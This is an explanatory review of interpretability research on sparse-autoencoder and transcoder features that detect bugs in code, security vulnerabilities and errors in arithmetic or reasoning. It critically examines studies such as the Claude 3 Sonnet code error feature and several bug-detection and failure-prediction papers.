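# Dictionary features that detect errors in code, arithmetic and reasoning steps

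## What a dictionary feature is and what it means for one to detect an error

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can recognise. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to predict the next token. A dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large set. Researchers call these entries features, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script or a function that adds two numbers. Some correspond to mistakes, such as a bug in a program. Researchers can use these features to look for signs of an error inside the model, separately from what the model writes about it.

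### From activations to features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which holds the neurons and works on one token at a time. Every block adds its output to a running sum, a vector called the residual stream, which later blocks read. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

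Early attempts to interpret models one neuron at a time went badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. These directions would overlap, but this would do little harm because few concepts are present at once. A good description of the activations would then need more directions than the space has dimensions, with only a handful active at a time.

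That explanation is now in dispute. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. The case for dictionaries is weaker than it looked in 2023, but few interpretability tools work on raw neurons yet.

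The commonest dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a frozen model's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write it as follows. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

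ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per active feature:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$$

Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}\|$$

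The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term charges a price, set by $\lambda$, for every bit of feature activity.

A toy example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose the residual stream is two numbers wide and the dictionary has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no decoder bias, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The activation is (3, 4). Setting the features to 3, 4 and 0 reconstructs it exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. Setting them to 0, 0 and 4.8 gives (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.48, for a total of 0.52. Training therefore favours using the third feature alone, even though the first two together reconstruct the activation exactly.

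Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Failing to find a feature for some kind of mistake is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of it.

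### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what the activations contain at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a similar sparse middle layer, so it can stand in for the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses one transcoder per layer, each with 163,840 features. A cross-layer transcoder instead reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found features that nearly copy single neurons. In late layers, these features often make up half or more of all feature activity. They also tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained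 from a different random start. The other features vary more between runs, which is a reason to check whether a newly found error feature also appears in a second dictionary.

A crosscoder reads and reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. Each feature sums evidence from all of them and has a separate decoder direction for each, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature instead of ten. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) also trains crosscoders across different models, which gives a shared list of features for comparing them. Joint training may combine less information across layers than intended, because *fmxcoders*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, reports that only one or two layers on average drive each feature of a standard crosscoder.

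An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others on one particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one by replacing the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, adding back whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and holding the attention patterns fixed. Each direct influence then equals the source feature's activity times a connection weight. For the prompt 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Such interventions matter because the replacement model could reach the same output as the original by a different mechanism. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another, which limits their use for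 checking reasoning steps.

### How a feature gets its meaning

Training produces numbered features without names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and identifying what they share, either themselves or with another language model. They can also multiply the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding, a technique known as the logit lens, to list the tokens that the feature makes more likely. A third method is steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs and watching the output. Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Ablation sets a feature to zero, which amounts to subtracting its contribution from the residual stream.

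Bricken and colleagues held that in a good dictionary, a feature's downstream effects should match what activates it, but often they don't. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features from two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match its logit-lens tokens, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those logit-lens tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of zero, yet steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

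The reason is that an SAE feature has two sets of weights: the encoder reads from the residual stream, and the decoder writes into it (Liu and Deng, 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*). The training loss does not force the two to concern the same tokens. Liu and Deng also found features whose main measurable effect is on where the next layer's attention goes, which a list of promoted tokens would not show. In the Gemma models that Arad and colleagues studied, middle-layer features scored low on both input and output. A concept as abstract as "this is wrong" seems likely to sit in those layers. If it does, neither word list will identify it, and researchers will have to rely on controlled comparisons and steering.

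### Probes, averaged directions and scores

Several of the best-known results about models and their errors come from linear probes and difference-in-means directions rather than dictionaries. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, for instance from right and wrong sums. It learns one weight per dimension and outputs a score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a large set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers choose the property a probe is trained to detect, but they don't choose what a dictionary's features detect. A difference-in-means direction is cruder than a probe. Researchers compute it by subtracting the average activation on right sums from the average on wrong ones, then use it to score new text or to steer the model.

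Either can do better or worse than an SAE feature, depending on which feature is chosen. On the steering benchmark AxBench, in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues report scores of 0.322 for difference-in-means, 0.293 for unfiltered SAE features, and 0.546 for the SAE features that remained after they discarded those with low output scores. Prompting the model scored 1.075.

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random wrong item a higher score than a random right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the share of items that are wrong, so it is easy to read too much into it. For example, suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong sums and 10% of right ones. If half of all sums are wrong, about 89% of the sums it flags are wrong. If one in twenty is wrong, that falls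 to about 30%, but the AUROC is the same. At this lower base rate, calling every sum right would be 95% accurate without detecting any errors.

### What "detects an error" can mean

The line 15 + 7 = 23 contains an error, since the sum is 22. Three different signals could each be described as detecting it.

A feature detects the error in "15 + 7 = 23" if it is active at "23" because the sum is wrong. Testing this requires comparisons that change whether the sum is correct and little else. The feature should stay off for "16 + 7 = 23", which ends in the same token, and activate for "15 + 7 = 21". It should still activate when the sum is reworded ("fifteen plus seven makes twenty-three"), and stay off for correct sums near words like "mistake". Ablating it should make the model less likely to call "15 + 7 = 23" wrong, and clamping it on during a correct sum should make the model treat that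 sum as wrong. Without these interventions, we can't rule out that the feature responds to the error but the rest of the model doesn't use it. Templeton and colleagues tested separately what activates a code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and how it affects the model's output.

These comparisons matter because a feature that appears to detect reasoning may only be responding to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that separated reasoning text from other text and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. Counterexamples written with the help of a language model ruled out all the remaining features they examined. Their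 mathematical sketch suggests that the sparsity penalty favours consistent cues such as "wait" over reasoning itself, which varies in a great many directions. Error features may have the same problem, because errors are at least as varied and transcripts that contain them are full of "wait" and "incorrect".

A failure predictor can score high before the text contains a mistake. After "15 + 7 =", the score may already be high because the model often gets sums with a carry wrong, and it would be just as high if the model went on to write the correct answer, 22. The evidence for a failure predictor is its accuracy on new problems, reported with the base rate and compared with simple baselines such as the length of the problem or the probability the model assigned to its own answer. If the AUROC falls to 0.5 among equally hard sums, the score was measuring difficulty. Such a score can still be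 useful for deciding which answers to double-check, but it is not evidence that the model represents the mistake.

A correction feature makes the model more likely to continue with something like "Wait, 15 + 7 is 22". Only intervention can show this. Raising the feature should produce more corrections, and ablating it should produce fewer. The experimenter also has to raise it after a correct step, such as 15 + 7 = 22. If "Wait" becomes as common there as it does after an error, the feature starts a re-check whether or not anything is wrong. The experimenter should count repaired answers rather than uses of "wait" because, as Ma and colleagues point out, steering a feature for that token can increase the word even if the feature doesn't represent reflection.

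Although one feature could in principle do all of this, the split between input and output features makes it more plausible that a model that corrects itself has an error feature in one place and a correction feature in another, connected by a path that can fail.

### Reading a mistake and writing one

It also matters whether the user or the model wrote the 23. The model can compare a user's sum with its own calculation, but if the model wrote the 23, that calculation may be the one that produced the error.

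Models tend to fix a mistake attributed to someone else but leave the same mistake in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures this "blind spot" and reports rates of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% over fourteen open models. These are older and mostly smaller models, so the figures are poor guides to current ones, but the distinction between a model's own errors and those attributed to others still applies to any experiment on error features.

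Errors in a model's own output can be planted or natural. An experimenter can insert 15 + 7 = 23 into the model's half of a conversation, or wait for the model to get a sum wrong. Planted errors are easy to control, but the model may assign them a lower probability than its natural errors, and a feature could be responding to that low probability instead of the error. Natural errors can create a selection problem, because if the sample contains only mistakes that the model left uncorrected, its rate of self-correction is zero by construction. A feature found on planted sums therefore needs a second test on sums that the model got wrong itself, including some that it later corrected.

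## Features that fire on bugs in code the model reads

Code is a good place to look for error features because researchers can often check whether a program is wrong by running it. The best-known example is feature 1M/1013764 in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues call the code error feature. It comes from the smallest of the three dictionaries they trained. Their tests concern code that the model reads, whereas *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers predicting failure before the model has written anything.

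### The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The first test was a short Python function that adds two arguments but contains a misspelled variable name, "rihgt". The feature became active at the misspelling and stayed active almost continuously afterwards. To check whether it was specific to Python or responded to any typo, Templeton and colleagues tried other inputs. The feature was active on similar bugs in C and in Scheme, whose nested-bracket syntax looks very different from Python's, but not on typos in English prose. It was also active on code that divides by zero and on function calls with invalid input, neither of which involves a spelling mistake. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code.

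The texts in the dataset that activated the feature most strongly include a Lisp macro that divides 1 by 0, C code that writes to memory address zero, and a shell script that exits with status 1, the conventional signal for failure. Many of the examples contain names that indicate a problem, such as the functions "thisFunctionCrashes" and "hahahaICrash", the module "notAValidPythonModule" and a web address that starts with "wrong.host". Programmers seem to have written these examples on purpose, to see what happens when code fails. The names may explain some of the feature's activity on those texts, but they can't explain its activity on "rihgt" or the division by zero.

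Nearly all of these programs would crash or report a failure, so the feature may mean something closer to "this code will fail when it runs" than "the programmer made a mistake". Silent bugs, such as a function named "add" that multiplies, are mistakes that don't make the code fail. To notice that bug, the model would have to compare what the function does with its name. Claude 3 Sonnet represents what some functions do. Another feature, 1M/697189, was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add, but not when it defined "bar" to multiply. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. The published tests don't show whether the code error feature uses this kind of information.

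The researchers then clamped the feature to see whether it affects what the model writes. They ran three experiments:

- They gave the model correct code and clamped the feature to a large positive value. The model continued with an invented error message.
- They gave it code with a bug and clamped the feature to a large negative value. The model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug.
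- They kept the negative clamp and added ">>>" to the end of the prompt, which is what Python's interactive shell prints when it is waiting for a new line of code. The model wrote the code again without the bug.

The strongest part of the evidence is the match between what activates the feature and what it causes, since features often lack such a match. The model's rewriting of the code is the most striking result but also the least secure, because, as the researchers point out, it depends on the details of the prompt. It happened when the researchers suppressed the feature's activity, and the model carried on as though the session contained working code. In ordinary self-correction, an active error signal would have to lead to the repair, so this result doesn't show a model noticing a mistake and fixing it.

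The negative clamp puts the model in a state that the feature never produces by itself, because the feature is never negative in normal use. The experiment therefore shows that the model is sensitive to this direction, but not that ablating the feature would be enough to make the model overlook a bug.

### How much the examples can support

Templeton and colleagues support their interpretation of the code error feature with individual prompts that they chose. They did not measure how often the feature misses a bug or is active on correct code. For four simpler features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations each for how well the text matched the proposed meaning. They explain that it is hard to measure how reliably a feature responds to its concept because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. This is less of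 an obstacle for code than for most subjects, because a researcher can plant a bug in each of a few thousand working functions and count how often the feature is active before and after.

*EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, a review published when the study came out, complains of "cherry-picked proofs of concept" and argues that the work does not yet show SAEs to be competitive tools for diagnosis and debugging. Another essay, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praises the code bug feature but objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most. It argues that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The code bug feature could behave similarly, with strong activity indicating a bug and weak activity indicating something vaguer, such as code about testing. A reader commenting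 on the essay raised the possibility that weak activity in several other features could jointly represent a code error, in which case no single feature would give a complete reading.

The researchers suspect that many features represent different kinds of error, and they don't claim to have found them all. Two other findings in their study make this likely. First, features tend to split as the dictionary grows. For example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Second, whether a concept gets its own feature depends on how often it appears in the training data. The researchers estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. Common bugs such as undefined names may therefore have several features each, and unusual bugs may have none.

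### Features for talk about errors

A feature can respond to the word "error" when there is no error in the text. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features from open models, lists one in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B with the label "terms related to software bugs and their tracking". The ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of "bug", as we'd expect of a feature for discussing bugs. It would presumably also be active on "this release has no known bugs". A GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia has the label "error messages indicating technical issues" and promotes "occurred", "error" and "message", which fit phrases like "an error occurred".

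Claude's code error feature was active at "rihgt", where the text contained a fault but no error message. This distinguishes it from a feature that only recognises error messages. A model can recognise an error message without being able to find the fault itself, because the computer has already found it. The feature's effect on the output isn't enough to make this distinction, since clamping the feature also makes the model produce error messages.

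Language models wrote the labels on these Neuronpedia pages, and the other information there often gives them little support. A feature from layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B is labeled "phrases related to programming errors or coding issues", but it promotes "IntoConstraints", "tvguidetime" and "PhysRev". A Llama 3.1 8B feature labeled as concerning bugs in software development promotes "Sachs" and "roll". Middle-layer features often have uninformative word lists, so these mismatches don't refute the labels, but the labels then depend on one language model's reading of the activating text. One transcoder feature has two automatic labels, one describing code with keywords such as "unable", "error" and "parsing", and the other just "to".

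A feature's depth in the model also hints at what it detects. Neuronpedia has a feature for "references to errors and error handling in coding contexts" at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. By that point the model has had only one layer to combine information across tokens, so the feature can hardly detect much more than vocabulary. Anyone who wants to use a public feature as a bug detector should first test it on a pair like the "rihgt" function and its corrected version.

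### Scoring features on labelled bugs in Java

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, measured how well features separate buggy code from correct code across a whole dataset, which the work on Claude did not do. They used ready-made SAEs for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and tested them on bugs that each sit within a single Java function. Defects4J has 488 of these bugs from real projects, GitHub-Bug Java has 90 from commits made in 2023, and a third collection has 162 that researchers planted in solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Every buggy function comes with its repaired version, so the base rate is 50%.

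For each feature $j$, they computed the average size of the change between the two versions over the $p$ training pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left|f_j(\text{buggy}_i)-f_j(\text{patched}_i)\right|$$

They kept the features with the largest $\Delta_j$ and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to label individual functions as buggy or not. They trained on 80% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and repeated this for every layer and for different numbers of features.

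The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged functions that are buggy) with recall (the share of buggy functions that the classifier flags). The best score was 0.89, for Gemma 2B on GitHub-Bug Java. GPT-2 Small reached 0.76 on Defects4J, and Gemma 2B led on HumanEval with 0.67. The SAE features beat classifiers based on word frequencies and three language models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT).

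These scores are less impressive than they look. When half the functions are buggy, a classifier that flags every function has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The best result on HumanEval is no higher than that. The 0.89 may be partly luck, because it comes from the smallest dataset, where a fifth of the data is only about 36 functions, and is the best of many combinations of layer and feature count. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and can barely program, so its 0.76 on real bugs suggests that the task doesn't require much understanding of code.

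The method of choosing features also favours sensitivity to edits over sensitivity to bugs. Suppose one feature is higher by 2 in every buggy function, while another is higher by 2 in half of them and lower by 2 in the other half. Both have $\Delta_j = 2$, but only the first is a sign of a bug. A similar problem affects one of the study's examples, a Java function that builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. Feature 6111 in GPT-2 Small is more active around the code that joins the pieces of the address. Melo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can locate the risky region. But the repaired function also joins pieces of an address, so the feature may mark an operation in which bugs are common rather than the bug itself.

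The researchers raise a version of this worry. They cite evidence that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can produce features that look about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and conclude that their own features may reflect superficial patterns in the text. Scores also fell when they trained on one dataset and tested on certain others, although Gemma 2B's fell less than GPT-2 Small's.

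### Larger models and security bugs

Most of the 2026 work concerns vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained SAEs on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and added a third term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{recon} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{sparse} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{class}$$

The extra term, $\mathcal{L}_{class}$, penalises the dictionary when a simple classifier on its features mislabels a function. The labels therefore shape the features, as they would shape a probe. This addresses a weakness of ordinary SAEs, whose training objective gives little incentive to represent a rare, faint signal. In these models, the average difference between activations for vulnerable and safe code was less than 5% of the overall activation size in deep layers. The difference was easiest to detect in the middle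 layers and harder to detect in later ones.

The study compares this method with an SAE trained without the labels and with a plain linear probe. The table gives the results for CodeLlama-7B. The first number is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable code that the detector flags and the share of safe code that it does not flag, so guessing gives 50%. The second is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and falls quickly when false alarms outnumber correct detections.

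| Detector | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 81.7% / 0.39 | 72.7% / 0.15 | 49.9% / −0.01 |
| SAE without labels | 77.2% / 0.63 | 62.7% / 0.18 | 50.2% / 0.07 |
| SAE with labels (SAGE) | 88.4% / 0.79 | 64.5% / 0.24 | 54.8% / 0.11 |

Whether the dictionaries beat the probe depends on the measure. On PrimeVul, where safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 44 to 1, the probe caught 70% of the vulnerable functions, but only 6% of its alarms were correct. SAGE caught 32%, and 18% of its alarms were correct. A stricter threshold usually produces fewer false alarms but misses more vulnerable functions. All of these measures use a single threshold per detector, so they don't show how much of SAGE's advantage comes from better features and how much from a stricter threshold.

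Every method does far worse on the second and third datasets. Shan and colleagues trained a separate detector for each dataset, so the drop doesn't come from applying a detector to a dataset it wasn't trained on. They attribute it to gaps in the models' knowledge of newer kinds of attack. BigVul may also contain more shortcuts. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, report that earlier researchers measured an F1 of 68% for StarCoder2 on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul, which has more careful labels. Shan and colleagues removed near-duplicates from BigVul, which should help, but they say their method reduces the risk of learning shortcuts such as coding style without eliminating it.

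About 220 features were enough to recover 95% of SAGE's best performance, which makes the detector convenient to inspect by hand. But the labels had already pushed the dictionary to concentrate information about vulnerability, so this result is not evidence that the model itself stores that information in a few hundred units.

### Whether the features read the fault or the style of faulty code

The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is the best candidate for a feature that responds to the bug itself, because it was active on the misspelled name "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on typos in prose. A further test would be to misspell the name everywhere in the function, so that the code looks odd but works. The evidence suggests that the detectors trained on labelled datasets are more likely to respond to patterns that tend to accompany faulty code.

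*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Java study with several of the same authors, examined eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using probes and difference-in-means directions instead of dictionaries. Its main dataset has 1,618 pairs of C code from before and after a security fix. In 87–88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along the "vulnerable" direction than the fixed one. But when a probe classified each piece of code on its own, the best AUROC was about 0.65. Removing the effect of code length or using a small nonlinear probe barely changed that figure.

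Both results can be true. If a function's position along the direction varies by 50 units depending on what the program is for, and a security fix moves it by 1, comparing the two versions of a function reveals the shift almost every time. But a single function's position is a poor guide to whether it is safe, because the program's purpose affects that position much more than the fix does. Probe results from the same models support this explanation. The probes could tell one type of vulnerability from another with a median AUROC of 0.877, so the activations carry much more information about the kind of code than about whether it is safe.

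Even the 87–88% result may not reflect security. In every pair, the vulnerable version is the older one, so the direction may partly capture what revised code looks like. The researchers acknowledge this and say that comparing pairs in which someone tidied the code without fixing anything would address it, but the only such dataset they cite, in C++, has 16 examples. A direction learned from memory bugs also correctly ordered 80% of the pairs with resource leaks. This could mean that the models represent unsafe code in general, or that fixes of all kinds share surface traits such as an extra check. The direction is nearly the same from layer 3 to layer 23, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, since judging whether an attacker could exploit a function should take more than three layers.

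Probes are more accurate when each one targets a single type of weakness. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports accuracies of 71–87% for five types. For one of them, faulty certificate checking, each of 960 attention heads carried enough information for a probe to reach 65% accuracy, whereas no head did for path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. One plausible reason is that programmers often switch off certificate checks with a single visible setting, while path traversal depends on where the file name came from. When the fault is a visible setting, a detector can succeed by recognizing those few characters, without representing their consequences.

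Al Atiiq and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B classifies 472 C and C++ functions and found that the attention heads that differed most between safe and vulnerable code focused more sharply on safe code. They infer that the model detects familiar safety patterns, such as checks on the length of an input, and classifies code as vulnerable when these are missing. Their interventions fit this poorly. If the inference were right, disabling one of these heads should make the model classify safe code as vulnerable. On a sample that the model had originally classified correctly, disabling one in layer 0 cut detection of vulnerable functions to 62%, while the model still recognised 95% of the safe ones. Zeroing 20 neurons in layer 7 that were more active on vulnerable code cut detection to 51%, again with little effect on safe code. The model seems to classify code as vulnerable only when it detects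 some positive sign of danger.

None of these results sets a limit on how well language models can find bugs. As Melo and colleagues note, models now discover previously unknown vulnerabilities in real systems by themselves. A model that works through a program step by step can gather evidence that isn't in its activations after a single reading.

Al Atiiq and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone adds a check that looks right but protects nothing, which could fool a detector that relies on safety patterns. The same edit would also test whether a feature responds to the bug itself. Such a feature should stay active after the edit, and it should switch off when someone fixes the bug without adding any of the usual checks.

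## Features that predict whether the model's own code will fail

After a model reads a programming problem, its activations may already indicate whether the code it is about to write will work. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng look for features that indicate this in Gemma 2 2B. Unlike the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, these features have no mistake to respond to yet, so they can at best predict failure.

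The problems come from MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 short Python exercises. Each prompt contains a task description, three tests, and the line "# Solution:". The model wrote one answer per problem at temperature 0, so it always chose the most probable token. An answer counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did. Tahimic and Cheng recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in all 26 layers and used ready-made SAEs to split it into features. They used 50% of the problems to choose features, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the remaining 40% for evaluation.

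### Two rules for choosing features

The method comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who searched for features that indicate whether a model recognises the name of a player, film, city or song. It has two ways of scoring a feature. The t-statistic compares how strongly feature $j$ is active before wrong answers and before right ones:

$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{wrong}}-\mu_j^{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(\sigma_j^{\text{wrong}})^2}{N^{\text{wrong}}}+\dfrac{(\sigma_j^{\text{right}})^2}{N^{\text{right}}}}}$$

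Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activity, leaving out prompts on which it is off, and $N$ is the number of prompts of each kind. The separation score ignores strength and compares how often the feature is active, where $f$ is the share of prompts on which it is on:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{right}}-f_j^{\text{wrong}}$$

Reversing the subtraction in either formula gives the score for the opposite outcome.

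The two scores can rank features very differently. Suppose a feature is active on half of the problems the model will get right and a fifth of those it will get wrong, always with a strength of 3. Its separation score is 0.3 and its t-statistic is 0. If another feature is active on every problem, with an average strength of 3 before wrong answers and 2 before right ones, its separation score is 0 but its t-statistic may be large. Tahimic and Cheng used the t-statistic to choose features for prediction, reasoning that confidence comes in degrees. For steering, they used the separation score because they wanted features that behave like switches. They discarded any feature that was active on more than 2% of a sample of general text, then took the highest-scoring feature across all layers.

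| Layer and number | Purpose | Score | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 14439 | Predict right answers | t = 5.086 | A mixture with no obvious theme |
| 19, 5441 | Predict wrong answers | t = 5.680 | Mostly "None" and its variants |
| 16, 11225 | Steer towards right answers | s = 0.221 | Spaces, tabs and comment marks |
| 25, 2853 | Steer towards wrong answers | s = 0.201 | Variants of "eight" |

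The separation scores are low for features meant to act as switches. A score of 0.221 could mean the feature is active before 60% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues found features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. They also required each feature to do well on players, films, cities and songs separately, which guards against quirks of one dataset. Tahimic and Cheng had only one benchmark, so they couldn't apply this check.

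Luck could also have played a part, because the search began with more than 400,000 features. Even if none of them carried any information, we'd expect the largest t-statistic to be around 4.5 under idealised assumptions, which is not far below 5.086. The published formula can also inflate the t-statistic, because it divides by the total number of prompts but averages only over those where the feature is active. For a feature active on a quarter of prompts, this doubles the score. The results on the held-out problems are therefore better evidence than the selection scores.

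### An alarm that almost always goes off

On held-out problems, the feature for wrong answers had an F1 of 0.821 (precision 0.703, recall 0.985), and the feature for right answers had an F1 of 0.504 (precision 0.362, recall 0.828). Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. They suggest using the feature for wrong answers to flag code for developers to review.

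However, 70.1% of the answers were wrong. A rule that predicts failure every time has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.701\times 1}{0.701+1}=0.824$$

This is slightly better than the feature. We can also estimate the feature's results on individual problems, because the published percentages all fit a test set of 388 answers, 272 wrong and 116 right. The table shows how many answers each rule makes its prediction for.

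| Rule | Wrong answers (272) | Right answers (116) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 5441 predicts failure | 268 | 113 | 0.821 |
| Predict failure every time | 272 | 116 | 0.824 |
| Feature 14439 predicts success | 169 | 96 | 0.504 |
| Predict success every time | 272 | 116 | 0.460 |

The detector flags 381 of the 388 answers, including 113 of the 116 correct ones, so a developer who relied on it would review 98% of the code. This happens naturally when the threshold is set to get a high F1, most answers are wrong, and the detector is weak, because missing a wrong answer then lowers F1 more than raising a false alarm does.

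The base rate also explains the supposed asymmetry between the two features. Both have an AUROC of about 0.6, so they rank problems about equally well, but only the feature for right answers beats its constant rule, which makes the same prediction for every answer. That feature is also the better warning of errors when used in reverse. Of the 123 answers for which it did not predict success, 103 (84%) were wrong, compared with 70% of all answers.

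Tahimic and Cheng interpret the feature for wrong answers as a detector of irregularities, partly because it promotes "None". But the tokens a feature promotes don't reliably show what activates it, and at this point in the prompt there is no code that could be irregular.

Tahimic and Cheng also report that the alarm's F1 rises with temperature, reaching 0.986 at a temperature of 1.4. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, so it changes the answers but not the feature's activity at the end of the prompt. If a share $p$ of the answers fail, the constant rule, which always predicts failure, has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. This reaches 0.986 when about 97% fail, a plausible rate for a 2-billion-parameter model at that temperature. More failures would also lower the F1 of the feature for right answers. They observed this drop and attributed it to the feature's reliance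 on formatting.

Ferrando and colleagues got somewhat better results with the t-statistic. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, they found a feature that separated wrong answers about films, cities and songs from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732. The feature was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its meaning therefore fits its use as a sign of uncertainty more clearly than that of a feature that promotes "None".

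### What steering fixed and what it broke

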